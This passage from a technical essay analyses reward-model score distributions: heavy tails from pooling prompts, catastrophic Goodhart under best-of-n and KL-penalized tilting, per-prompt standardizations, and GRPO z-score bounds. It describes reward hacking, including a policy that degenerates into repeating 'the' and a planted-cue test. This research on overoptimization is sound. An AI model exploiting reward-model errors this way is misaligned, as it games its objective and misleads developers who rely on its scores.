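A pool of Gaussians can be heavy-tailed if their scales vary continuously. If the variances s² follow an inverse-gamma distribution (the distribution of one over a gamma variable), the pooled scores follow a Student t distribution, which has a power-law tail. A moderate spread of scales is enough. With five degrees of freedom, 90% of prompts have scales between 0.67 and 2.09 times a reference value, and the pooled scores have an excess kurtosis of 6. If the variances instead follow an exponential distribution, the pooled scores follow a Laplace distribution.

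In the analytic models of optimization, true reward levels off under best-of-n when the error is Laplace but not when it is Gaussian. Someone who fits one distribution to the errors from all prompts could therefore predict a plateau that does not occur on any single prompt.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues (2024) draw a serious conclusion from heavy tails. They write the proxy reward as the true reward V plus an error X. Their argument starts from the fact that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

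The construction raises the probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c, and leaves relative probabilities unchanged among the scores above t and among those below it. The mean rises by roughly c or more, since the scores above t are all at least t. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about c/t times the negative logarithm of the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, that negative logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

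Suppose a score exceeds t with probability t^(−3) for t above 1. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% raises the mean by 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 raises the mean by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. For a Gaussian with the same standard deviation (0.87), a 15-point increase in the mean would require 150 nats.

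Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models, where generating text only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed while the true reward is light-tailed, some policies have a proxy reward that grows without limit as their KL divergence from the reference policy shrinks to zero. These policies are no better than the reference policy, because a light-tailed true reward can't rise as the KL divergence vanishes.

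They also proved that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This follows mainly from independence. The tilting factor exp((X + V)/β) is a product of one factor for X and one for V, so when the two are independent, tilting raises V just as it would without error. Two further theorems replace the KL penalty with a cutoff that keeps only responses scoring above t. If the error is independent of V, average true reward falls back to its original mean as t rises when the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, but grows without limit when the error's tail is sufficiently light.

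In simulations of best-of-n with n up to 65,536, true reward rose steadily when the error was Gaussian. In five of the six combinations with Student t or lognormal error, true reward began to fall when n reached about 100 to 1,000. One of those five combined Gaussian true reward with error from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Pooling Gaussian prompts whose scales span a threefold range can produce a distribution of that shape.

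So would a pool that is heavy-tailed only because scales differ permit catastrophic Goodhart? It wouldn't, because the construction moves probability toward the highest scores in the distribution, and a policy can't move probability from one prompt to another. Users or the training set decide which prompts arrive. If each prompt is Gaussian, Mroueh's limit of s(x)·√(2·KL) applies to each one separately. The best way to divide an average KL budget K among the prompts is in proportion to s(x)², which gives an average gain of

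√(2 · K · V_W),

where V_W is the average within-prompt variance. For the t distribution with five degrees of freedom, V_W is 1.67, and a budget of 0.01 nats buys at most 0.18 points. Reading the pool as one distribution would suggest that the same budget could buy any gain at all. The theorems are therefore about within-prompt tails, and a pooled histogram is the wrong place to look for their premise.

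### Sampling without fixed prompts

Kwa and colleagues then measured tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens. They also had Llama 2 7B-chat generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting with five random tokens, and scored those with Starling.

The paper used Q-Q plots to compare the sorted scores with the values expected from a Gaussian or an exponential. Pythia's scores for the random sequences were close to Gaussian. Starling's were harder to interpret. They had one hump, a slight right skew and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The Hill estimate was around 0.20 at the high end but fluctuated elsewhere, and an outlier in the exponential Q-Q plot left it unclear whether the tail was light or heavy. On the text from Llama, Starling's scores had a left skew, the Hill plot never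 settled, and the exponential Q-Q plot bent downward, as expected for a light tail. The paper concluded that the reward models looked light-tailed, giving more weight to the Llama sample because training doesn't start from random tokens.

Neither sample has the kind of within-prompt distribution the theorems require. The random sequences come from a single distribution rather than a mixture of prompts, but no developer would optimize the policy that generated them. The Llama sample is closer to real use, but it has the mixture problem. If the five opening tokens count as the prompt, the sample has one response to each of 16,000 prompts, so offsets can't be separated from scales. The left skew, for instance, could be a property of the responses or come from openings that have both low means and large scales.

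The light tail is some evidence against heavy tails being common among the openings. If a tenth of the openings had heavy tails on a similar scale, about 1,600 of the scores would come from heavy-tailed distributions, and some of them would probably stand out. But Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^22 possible openings, and each one has far too little weight for the inequality above to be informative about that opening.

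Random sampling also misses rare texts, so they searched for high-scoring token sequences with an optimization method designed to find adversarial inputs. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain roughly 0.02 points and add about 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama. That is very little reward for so much divergence, the opposite of what catastrophic Goodhart requires. They note that a stronger search might find something worse.

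A light-tailed score doesn't guarantee good results. It usually means that the error is light-tailed too, though heavy tails in the error and the true reward could in principle cancel. The assumption that error is independent of true reward is less secure. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, which independent light-tailed error can't explain, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true reward depend on each other.

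In their example, the scale of the error varies between responses. True reward is a standard Gaussian, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when true reward lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Selecting for very high scores then picks responses with large errors, so true reward stays inside that band. They give the limit of true reward as 0, but it should be 1, because responses at the top of the band need the least error to reach a high score. Within a single prompt, as in a pool, the component with the widest spread supplies the extreme scores.

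Finally, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model with an artificial reward error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The proxy reward passed a billion, and the text degenerated into repetitions of that word. This confirms that training can reach the bad policies when the error has a heavy tail, but it doesn't show that ordinary reward models have one.

### Measurements on single prompts

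Early plots of reward model scores mostly pooled them across prompts. RewardBench (2024) included violin plots (smoothed histograms drawn sideways) of each model's scores over the whole benchmark. Few had a Gaussian shape, and fewer were centered on zero. The center is arbitrary, and the shape combines scores from chat, safety and reasoning prompts, with responses from many language models. Such a plot can show that two reward models use very different units, but not whether either model's scores are Gaussian on any given prompt.

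Aouad and colleagues made the best within-prompt measurement so far, and found left-skewed scores on all four of their prompts. They chose the prompts, which were about a scrolling script, a modal-logic agent, topics for motivational stories and a railway recruitment exam, without looking at the scores. With 8,192 responses per prompt, the standard error of the skewness is only about 0.03 for Gaussian data, so even the mildest value, −0.22, is many standard errors below zero. Q-Q plots of the standardized scores also departed from the Gaussian line, especially in the tails, so standardizing each prompt's mean and variance doesn't make its scores Gaussian.

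The creative-writing prompt had the strongest skew, −0.75, and an excess kurtosis of 1.19. Kurtosis depends on both tails, and with a left skew the extreme scores are probably mostly low ones, which best-of-n discards. The excess kurtosis is therefore not good evidence of a thick upper tail.

In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found something similar on a smaller scale. Their method decides after each response whether another is worth generating, and it assumes that a prompt's scores are Gaussian. The scores for one question they show were close to Gaussian, but for another, most scores were high and a few were far lower. They consider the second pattern occasional but important enough to correct for, so the method replaces any score below the 1st percentile of its expected distribution with the running mean. They also warn that pooling questions can hide such patterns.

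*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) covers a wider range of models, using 12 pairs of language model and reward model on prompts from three datasets of chat and safety questions. It describes the histograms for single prompts as "mostly smooth," with "a few modes" and sometimes skewed, and fits them with a smoothed histogram instead of a Gaussian. It does not report how many prompts had more than one mode.

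If responses are short enough, scoring every possible one removes sampling noise. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) did this for all one-token answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward models differed strikingly in the scale and range of their scores. But a histogram of these scores gives a nonsense token the same weight as "love", so it doesn't show the distribution of scores that a policy would produce, and its tail can't be used to predict what optimizing that policy does.

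### Two humps on math problems

In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) sampled 1,024 responses from the language model Tülu3-8B-SFT to each of nine random problems from GSM8K, a grade-school math dataset, and scored them with the reward model Tülu3-8B-RM. They describe the scores for each problem as having two humps and fit them with two Gaussians of different means and variances. They saw the pattern with all three of their reward models, and they use it to relate the n of best-of-n to the β of exponential tilting.

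Since each histogram covers a single problem, the humps can't come from prompt offsets. Faria and Smith suspect that the Bradley-Terry loss causes them by naturally separating responses into a preferred and a non-preferred cluster. Each cluster would be Gaussian because of the central limit theorem, as a network's output sums a huge number of terms.

The first part of this explanation is incomplete, because the loss pushes apart the two members of a pair but doesn't pull responses into groups. A response of medium quality wins some comparisons and loses others, so its best score is in the middle. If the distribution of response quality has one peak, a well-fitted reward model's scores will have one peak too. The loss can widen the gap between two kinds of response, particularly when the labels never conflict, but only if the responses already fall into two kinds.

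The second part is doubtful because the central limit theorem needs many nearly independent terms, and the terms inside a network all depend on the same text. It would also predict Gaussian scores for the four prompts of Aouad and colleagues, but those scores were clearly not Gaussian.

On math problems, the obvious candidates for the two kinds are right and wrong answers. Faria and Smith trained one of their reward models on pairs chosen with the answer key, so it learned this distinction directly. Wan and colleagues offer some support from other math benchmarks, where the pooled scores of correct answers and of incorrect answers were each roughly Gaussian, with a higher mean for correct answers.

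Pooling weakens that evidence, though. Suppose an easy problem has a mean score of 2 and 90% correct answers, and a hard one has a mean of −2 and 10% correct answers. Even if the reward model's scores don't distinguish correct from incorrect answers on either problem, the difference in offsets alone makes correct answers average 1.6 in the pool and incorrect ones −1.6.

The accuracy figures seem at first to contradict the explanation. With the same language model and reward model as in the histograms, the highest-scoring of 1,024 responses was correct on 74.3% of GSM8K problems, while the most common answer was correct on 86.3%. So on at least 12% of the problems, the most common answer was correct but the highest-scoring response was wrong. This couldn't happen if the upper hump contained all the correct answers and nothing else.

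But best-of-1,024 selects only the highest score, and the wider component has an advantage at that extreme. Suppose half of the responses to a problem are right, with a mean score of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and half are wrong, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The histogram has one hump for right answers and one for wrong answers, yet the top score out of 1,024 belongs to a wrong answer about one time in eight. The accuracy figures therefore rule out a clean split on many problems, but they are compatible with humps that mostly separate right answers from wrong ones.

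A better objection is that right and wrong answers can't produce two humps on a problem the model nearly always solves, and GSM8K should have many such problems for a model whose majority answer is right 86% of the time. If all nine random problems have two humps, something else must be separating the responses on at least some of them, such as formatting or whether the response finished before the length limit. The fits can't show whether all nine do, because fitting two Gaussians always returns two components, and a single left-skewed hump, like those Aouad and colleagues found, also takes two Gaussians to fit well. Faria and Smith don't compare their fit with a one-humped skewed distribution.

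Right and wrong answers still seem to me a likelier cause than the loss function alone, but the check would take little work and no new samples.

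## Choosing a per-prompt standardization

Measuring one prompt's distribution directly can take thousands of responses. Sampling a few dozen responses to each of many prompts, adjusting the scores prompt by prompt, and pooling the results takes less compute. Researchers have proposed several such adjustments, some for training rather than measurement, and they produce score distributions with very different shapes. None reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, but all change how responses to different prompts compare. This can make selection across prompts worse, as the *Poolwise* experiments showed for centering.

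### Centering and z-scores

Centering replaces a score with

r(x,y) − mu(x).

This removes the whole offset, both the free constant and any real difference in average quality. A z-score also divides by the scale:

z = (r(x,y) − mu(x)) / s(x).

Neither centering nor z-scoring changes the skewness or kurtosis of a prompt's own scores, because these measures use distances from the mean in units of the standard deviation. They do change the shape of the pooled distribution. Centering removes the humps and skewness caused by differing offsets, but not the excess kurtosis caused by unequal scales. After z-scoring, every prompt has mean 0 and variance 1, so the pool's skewness and excess kurtosis are the averages of the prompts' values. These averages describe a typical prompt but hide the differences between prompts. For example, if half the prompts have a skewness of −0.7 and half have +0.7, the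 pooled skewness is zero.

Z-scoring also removes the labeller noise level tau(x). Because tau(x) divides all of a prompt's scores, it also divides their standard deviation, so it cancels in the z-score. The z-score then measures a response's utility relative to the other responses to that prompt.

The drawback of z-scoring is that it gives a prompt with nearly interchangeable responses the same spread as one whose responses range from excellent to useless. Responses two standard deviations above and below the mean get z-scores of +2 and −2 on either prompt. At a scale of 0.1, they differ by 0.4 points, and annotators would prefer the better one 60% of the time. At a scale of 2, they differ by 8 points, and the preference would be nearly unanimous.

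Standardizing the scores changes the result of exponential tilting, because z-scores with a penalty weight β are equivalent to raw scores with a weight of β·s(x). For Gaussian scores, tilting on the raw scores gives a KL divergence of s(x)²/(2β²) nats from the original policy, so the divergence is 16 times as large for a prompt with a scale of 2 as for one with a scale of 0.5. Tilting on z-scores gives 1/(2β²) nats for both prompts.

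### Ranks in place of scores

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, keep only a response's rank. Their calibrated reward is

C(x,y) = P(r(x,y) > r(x,y′)) + ½ · P(r(x,y) = r(x,y′)),

where y′ is a random response from the reference policy to the same prompt. A response that beats 30% of the reference policy's responses gets 0.3. If no two responses tie, exactly 30% of responses get less than 0.3, and the same holds for every other value, so the calibrated reward is uniform between 0 and 1 on every prompt.

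The calibrated reward depends only on the ranks of the scores, which no strictly increasing transformation changes. It therefore removes the offset, the scale and the shape of the distribution, including the stretching that depends on whether one assumes logistic or Gaussian labeller errors. It is the only adjustment that removes all information about whether the scores are heavy-tailed. Gaussian, Laplace and power-law scores all end up with a skewness of 0 and an excess kurtosis of −1.2, and the best response in a thousand gets about 0.999 whether it scored 0.1 or 50 points above the runner-up.

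Calibrated rewards are not uniformly distributed when scores can tie. For example, if the reference policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and "yes" scores higher, the only calibrated rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.

Balashankar and colleagues plotted scores against ranks for 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the curves for most prompts deviated from a straight line, by differing amounts. They call this miscalibration, but the Bradley-Terry loss gives no reason to expect uniform scores. The plot is better read as evidence that offsets, scales and shapes vary by prompt than as evidence of a defect.

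One method trains a policy for the way people will use it, for instance with best-of-4 sampling afterwards. It calibrates the scores, transforms them, and then runs ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For best-of-4, the transformation is exp(10u), where u is the calibrated reward. The top tenth of responses covers 63% of this function's range, so every prompt gets the same steep upper end, which was chosen rather than measured.

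They trained versions of Google's PaLM-2 S model on two sets of dialogues, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and on summaries of Reddit posts. They estimated each calibrated reward from 100 reference responses and used a larger PaLM-2 M reward model to judge the results. The best-of-4 win rate against the base policy was up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. On harmlessness, the win rate was up to 5% higher when an attacker picked the worst of several responses. With the calibrated reward alone and ordinary sampling, the method beat its competitors on both dialogue tasks and matched them on summaries. Much of the gain in the best-of-4 and worst-of-several tests therefore probably comes from the added function. The judge agreed with human preferences only 76% to 78% of the time, though human raters often agree with one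 another no more than that.

Balashankar and colleagues also report that calibration reduces reward hacking. They added a phrase to the start of the preferred responses in the training data ("Sure" for helpfulness, a refusal for harmlessness), then tested on pairs where the rejected response started with the phrase instead. The calibrated reward models remained more accurate than the uncalibrated ones.

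This result is hard to reconcile with their proof that calibration preserves the order of responses. Accuracy on a pair depends only on which response scores higher, so exact calibration can't change it. The improvement must come from something else, perhaps training a separate network on calibrated scores, or ties between responses that beat the same number of references. They also didn't optimize a policy in this test, so it measures a reward model's reliance on a planted cue, which is only one part of reward hacking.

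When ranks are estimated from a sample of K references, sampling noise doesn't distort the shape of their distribution, because a new response from the reference policy is equally likely to beat any number of the references, from 0 to K, whatever the distribution of the scores. Individual estimates are less reliable. With K = 100, the general bound that Balashankar and colleagues cite guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that no calibrated reward for the prompt is off by more than 0.14. The typical error is smaller near the top, about 0.01 at the 99th percentile, but every response that beats all 100 references gets exactly 1, so these responses can't be ranked against each other. They make up about 1% of the reference policy's responses but 39% of those that best-of-64 selects.

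A known distribution is also convenient for training. The exponentially tilted policy has a normalizing constant, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, and a few rare high scores can dominate that average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that for standard Gaussian scores and β = 0.1, a usable estimate takes about 10^40 samples. For ranks the constant is exactly

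β · (exp(1/β) − 1),

or about 2,200 at β = 0.1, on every prompt. The KL divergence of the tilted policy is then the same everywhere too, 1.30 nats. Knowing the constant, they can train on single responses with their own rewards, where DPO needs pairs. On LeetCode programming problems, with the share of passed tests as the reward, their method raised the average pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 20.9% to 32.7%, and DPO raised it to 30.2%.

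Matrenok and colleagues point out that applying a further function to the ranks can restore a desired shape while keeping the constant computable. For example, the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution would make each prompt's scores exactly Gaussian, so a Gaussian histogram after this step would reveal nothing about the reward model.

### Comparison with a good response

Another option is to keep the Bradley-Terry unit and measure each score from a reference response to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed

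log σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reference response's score and σ is the logistic function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the logarithm of the probability that an annotator would prefer y to the reference. They derived it from the goal of sampling responses that count as "good", defined as beating the reference. The reference is necessary because a nonlinear function of the raw score would depend on the free constant c(x). Taking the difference first cancels it.

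The function is nearly linear well below the reference and flattens out above it toward zero, which it never reaches. A response five points below the reference gets −5.01, one equal to it gets −0.69, and one five points above gets −0.007. In their example, one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Tilting on raw scores with β = 1 would multiply the second response's probability relative to the first's by 10, even though a reward model probably can't measure the difference between them reliably. Tilting on the transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01.

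The transformation also changes the result of adding two reward models' scores. One response might beat its references 90% of the time on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Measured from the references, the two responses' raw scores have equal sums. The sum of the log-sigmoid scores corresponds to the chance that a response is good on both counts, which is 1.8 times as high for the first response.

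For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the scores, which they estimated from 64 responses per prompt. If the scores are Gaussian, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.19 standard deviations, so the point where the curve bends is somewhat uncertain.

The log-sigmoid is a poor choice for measuring shape because it compresses any upper tail into the range below zero and leaves the lower tail almost unchanged. It also doesn't remove the scale. For Gaussian scores with the reference at the 85th percentile, it makes the interval from the median to two standard deviations below it 1.1 times as long as the matching interval above the median when the scale is 0.1, and 1.9 times as long when the scale is 4. The skewness of pooled scores would therefore depend on the mix of scales.

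Later tests were also less kind to it as a training reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several transformations by training Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. They then measured the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, with a correction for length. With raw scores the policy collapsed to a win rate of 0.1%. The log-sigmoid prevented the collapse but reached only 47.6%, slightly worse than no training at all. Their own proposal reached 70.8%. It drops the logarithm and averages over M reference responses:

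(1/M) · Σ σ(r(x,y) − r_ref,i(x)).

This average is a soft version of the calibrated reward. Replacing σ with a step function that equals 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss would give the share of references that the response beats. Unlike the step function, σ depends on the size of the gap. When all responses to a prompt score within a tenth of a point of one another, they all get about 0.5, whereas their calibrated rewards would still cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

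Fu and colleagues credit the result to bounds on the reward, because very large rewards make it hard for PPO to learn to estimate future reward. Bounds can't fully explain the result, because clipping the score to within one standard deviation of its running mean also bounds it, yet the policy trained that way collapsed to a win rate of 0%. The running mean probably rises with the policy's scores, which raises the upper bound too. Subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation gave a win rate of 0.03%, but this is weak evidence about per-prompt z-scores, because all prompts shared one mean and one standard deviation. The collapse with raw scores was also partly due to a weak KL penalty, since increasing its weight tenfold improved the win rate.

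### When to stop sampling

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, standardized scores for a different reason, which was to decide when to stop sampling. Best-of-n draws the same number of samples for every prompt, even when the third response is already as good as the model is likely to produce. Stopping early needs a criterion for a good response, and the same score can't be used for every prompt. They took the median score of 960 responses to each of 100 prompts and found that the medians varied widely, even with the same model.

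Their benchmark is the 99th percentile of the scores for the prompt, κ(x), roughly what best-of-100 would find. They convert each score into an acceptance rate,

min{2 · σ(r(x,y) − κ(x)), 1},

which they interpret as the approximate probability that a user would accept the response. It equals 1 at the benchmark and everywhere above it, and falls toward 0 below it. The offset cancels again, but the scale remains. For Gaussian scores, the median response has an acceptance rate of 0.48 if the scale is 0.5 and 0.02 if the scale is 2.

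That dependence is deliberate, and it is sensible if the scores are log-odds of preference, because users will hardly notice the difference between responses half a point apart. But a scale can also reflect how long training ran or how far apart the network's internal representations were, and then the rule will stop too early on some prompts and too late on others.

The stopping rule comes from an economics puzzle called Pandora's box. A person opens boxes with random prizes, pays a cost c for each, and in the end keeps the best prize. When all boxes have the same known distribution, the best strategy is to stop at the first prize above a threshold τ, the value at which

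average of max(prize − τ, 0) = c.

Once the best prize found so far exceeds τ, opening another box costs more than the expected gain. For exponentially distributed prizes with mean 1 and a cost of 0.01 per box, τ is 4.6. One box in a hundred holds a prize above τ, so the search takes 100 boxes on average.

With a language model, the distribution is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it while sampling. After a minimum number of responses, it exponentiates the scores, takes those above the median, and fits a shifted exponential distribution to them. It uses this fit to make a cautious estimate of κ(x) and an optimistic estimate of what further sampling could bring. It stops once the best response so far exceeds the resulting threshold.

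The algorithm has to assume something about the tail, because there is a 72% chance that none of the responses in a sample of 32 reaches the true 99th percentile. But assuming that exp(r) has an exponential tail is a strong choice. It implies that the chance of a score above t falls like exp(−exp(t)/μ) for some constant μ, which is far faster than a Gaussian. For Gaussian scores with a scale of 0.5, this fit puts the 99th percentile 1.17 points above the median, which is almost exactly right. At a scale of 2, it gives 3.98 instead of 4.65, and it misses the 99.9th percentile by 1.7 points. On a prompt with a large scale or a heavy tail, the algorithm would tend to underestimate the scores that more sampling could find.

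Kalayci and colleagues tested the rule on 200 prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. For target average acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the rule needed 15% to 35% fewer generations than best-of-n, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. When both methods used the same average number of samples on a prompt, the rule found the higher score in more than 54% of comparisons at most cost settings. The rule and the evaluation both relied on the reward model, so these results measure savings in reaching a given score, not whether users would accept the responses.

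### The same five scores under each transformation

The table treats five scores, with mean −3 and standard deviation 1.87, as the complete distribution for one prompt. The log-sigmoid uses the second-best response as its reference, as a rough stand-in for the 85th percentile, and the acceptance rate uses the best response as its benchmark.

| Response | Score | Centered | Z-score | Calibrated reward | Log-sigmoid | Acceptance rate |
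|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5.0 | −2.0 | −1.07 | 0.1 | −2.13 | 0.01 |
| B | −4.0 | −1.0 | −0.53 | 0.3 | −1.31 | 0.02 |
| C | −3.5 | −0.5 | −0.27 | 0.5 | −0.97 | 0.04 |
| D | −3.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.7 | −0.69 | 0.06 |
| E | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.87 | 0.9 | −0.03 | 1.00 |
| Skewness | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0 | −0.19 | 1.49 |

Response E scores well above the other four. Centering and z-scoring preserve this separation, but the calibrated reward does not. The log-sigmoid changes the right skew to a slight left skew. The acceptance rate exaggerates E's separation because the other four responses all score more than three points below the benchmark.

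If E scored 5.5 instead of 0.5, its calibrated reward would still be 0.9, its log-sigmoid would rise from −0.03 to practically zero, and D's acceptance rate would drop from 0.06 to 0.0004. E's z-score would rise only from 1.87 to 1.97, even though its lead over D would grow from 3.5 points to 8.5. At 100 points above D, E's z-score would be 2.00, and it can never go higher, because raising E's score also raises the standard deviation used to compute its z-score.

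### Heavy tails from a small reference sample

In practice one has to estimate mu(x) and s(x), and using estimates changes the shape of the standardized score distribution even when the raw scores are exactly Gaussian. The direction of the change depends on which responses are used to compute the estimates.

Take m reference responses to a prompt, with mean score r̄ and sample standard deviation S (with m − 1 in the denominator), and standardize a new, independent response:

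z = (r − r̄) / S.

The numerator has variance s(x)²·(1 + 1/m), because the errors of the new score and of the mean add up. For Gaussian scores, S is independent of both. A Gaussian variable divided by an independent estimate of its standard deviation follows a Student t distribution, so

z / √(1 + 1/m) follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

Its tail is a power law. The probability that z exceeds a large t falls as t^(−(m − 1)).

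With eight references, z exceeds 4 about once in 290 responses, compared with once in 32,000 for a true standard Gaussian. The excess comes from error in the estimated scale S. On some prompts the references happen to lie close together, so S is far too small and ordinary responses get very large z-scores. With 32 references, values above 4 are still about seven times as common as under a standard Gaussian.

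For one prompt with one fixed set of references, new z-scores are still Gaussian, but their mean and standard deviation are slightly off. Pooling prompts that each have their own references produces the t distribution. The pool is heavy-tailed because it mixes Gaussians with unequal scales, and here the scales differ only because of estimation error. A researcher could z-score thousands of prompts with eight references each, find a power-law tail in the pool, and conclude that the reward model is prone to catastrophic Goodhart, even though the scores for each prompt are Gaussian.

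The obvious remedy is to use more references per prompt. When that is impractical, one can compare the pooled z-scores with the scaled t distribution instead of a Gaussian, for instance in a Q-Q plot, and check whether their tail is heavier than the t distribution's.

### Standardizing a group by its own scores

The opposite distortion arises when the mean and standard deviation are estimated from the same n responses whose scores are being standardized, as in GRPO. With the population standard deviation, which uses n rather than n − 1 in the denominator, no z-score can exceed √(n − 1) in absolute value.

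The proof takes two steps. Let one score lie a distance d from the group's mean. The other n − 1 deviations must add up to −d, and their squares have the smallest possible sum, d²/(n − 1), when they are all equal. The total of all squared deviations is therefore at least

d² + d²/(n − 1) = d² · n/(n − 1).

That total is n times the variance. Dividing by n and taking square roots shows that d is at most √(n − 1) standard deviations. This is Samuelson's inequality, which the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1968. Edmond Laguerre had found the same bound in 1880 while studying the roots of polynomials.

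The bound is 2 for five responses, which is why response E could not exceed it, and √7, or about 2.65, for eight. A group reaches the bound when all scores but one are equal. If one of eight responses scores higher than the other seven, and those seven are tied, it gets 2.65 and they each get −0.38, whether the gap is a hundredth of a point or a thousand points.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies GRPO for recommender systems, gives the corresponding values for the sample standard deviation, 2.47 and −0.35. If rewards can only change in fixed steps, a response one step better than seven equal ones gets the same standardized score as a full success among seven failures. Adding a small constant to the standard deviation breaks this equality, but noticeably only when the group's spread is about as small as the constant.

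In the extreme case of a group of two, standardization preserves only which response scored higher. Both scores lie equally far from their mean, and that distance is also the standard deviation, so the z-scores are always −1 and +1.

For Gaussian scores one can work out the whole distribution. The n deviations form a vector that is confined to n − 1 dimensions, because they sum to zero. Gaussian scores favor no direction in that space, and dividing by the standard deviation fixes the vector's length, so the standardized vector is equally likely to point anywhere on a sphere. Each z-score is √(n − 1) times one coordinate w of a random point on the unit sphere in n − 1 dimensions. The square of such a coordinate follows a beta distribution:

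z² / (n − 1) follows Beta(½, (n − 2)/2).

For a group of four, w² follows a Beta(½, 1) distribution, so it is below v with probability √v. The probability that |w| is below a equals the probability that w² is below a², which is a. So |w| is uniform between 0 and 1, and by symmetry z is uniform between −√3 and √3, or about −1.73 and 1.73. Standardizing four Gaussian scores per prompt by their own mean and standard deviation, then pooling them over many prompts, therefore produces a flat histogram with sharp edges.

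In groups of three, the z-scores cluster near the ends of their range, −1.41 and +1.41. In groups of five or more, the histogram has a single peak in the middle and slowly approaches a Gaussian as the group size n grows. Its excess kurtosis is −6/(n + 1).

The next table compares the two ways of estimating when the scores are Gaussian. A standard Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1, an excess kurtosis of 0, and 0.13% of its values above 3.

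| Responses used for the estimates | Separate references: s.d. of z | Separate references: share above 3 | Own group: largest possible z | Own group: excess kurtosis | Own group: share above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.94 | 3.7% | 1.73 | −1.20 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.3% | 2.65 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.11 | 0.54% | 3.87 | −0.35 | 0.02% |
| 32 | 1.05 | 0.30% | 5.57 | −0.18 | 0.07% |

Two researchers with the same reward model and eight responses per prompt could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the tail of its scores. The one who standardizes each group by its own scores would see a light tail even if the true scores followed a power law, because the bound holds for any distribution. Aouad and colleagues standardized 8,192 scores per prompt, which raises the bound to about 90 and makes the distortion negligible.

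Within a single group, z-scoring still preserves the sample's own skewness, as it must. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) works this out for rewards with two values, such as right and wrong. If a fraction p of the group is right, the skewness of the standardized scores is

(1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)).

The skewness is 2.27 with one right answer among eight and zero with four. Because the formula is convex for pass rates p below one half, variation in pass rates within that range raises the average skewness above the skewness at the average pass rate. For example, the average is 1.39 if half the groups have one right answer and half have three, compared with 1.15 if every group has two. The strong right skew of such a pool comes from the pass rates, since 0-or-1 rewards have no tail.

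A researcher who has only group-standardized scores can undo the compression. For each z-score, with the population standard deviation, compute

T = z · √(n − 2) / √(n − 1 − z²).

Up to a constant factor, T is the result of standardizing each response's score with the mean and standard deviation of the other n − 1 scores. T has no upper limit, and if the scores are Gaussian, it follows a Student t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. In a group of eight, a z-score of 2 becomes a T of 2.83, and a z-score of 2.6 becomes a T of 13. Groups of two have to be left out because their z-scores don't reflect how far apart the two scores are.

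## Predicting best-of-n gains prompt by prompt

Standardization changes the predicted gain and the plotted curve, and it can change the shape of a score distribution, but it doesn't change which response best-of-n picks. Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number, or applying any other strictly increasing function keeps the responses to a prompt in the same order, even if each prompt gets a different function.

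Landesberg proves this and checks it on five language model judges by fitting never-decreasing functions that map their scores to reference labels. The correlation between scores and labels rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible gain that best-of-n achieved fell by 0.3 percentage points. This small change is possible only because a never-decreasing function can have flat stretches, which create ties.

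Offsets matter when a system must judge whether the best of n responses is acceptable, not just which one is best. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an outside option, which people can choose instead of any of the responses, and subtracts its utility from every score for the prompt. This doesn't change the ranking, but a positive score now means that the response is acceptable.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) weighs the benefit of more samples against the time they take. Subtracting a time cost from a raw Bradley-Terry score makes little sense, so the method uses the calibrated reward. If the best response so far has rank u, then N more samples raise the best rank on average by

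(1 − u) − (1 − u^(N+1))/(N + 1).

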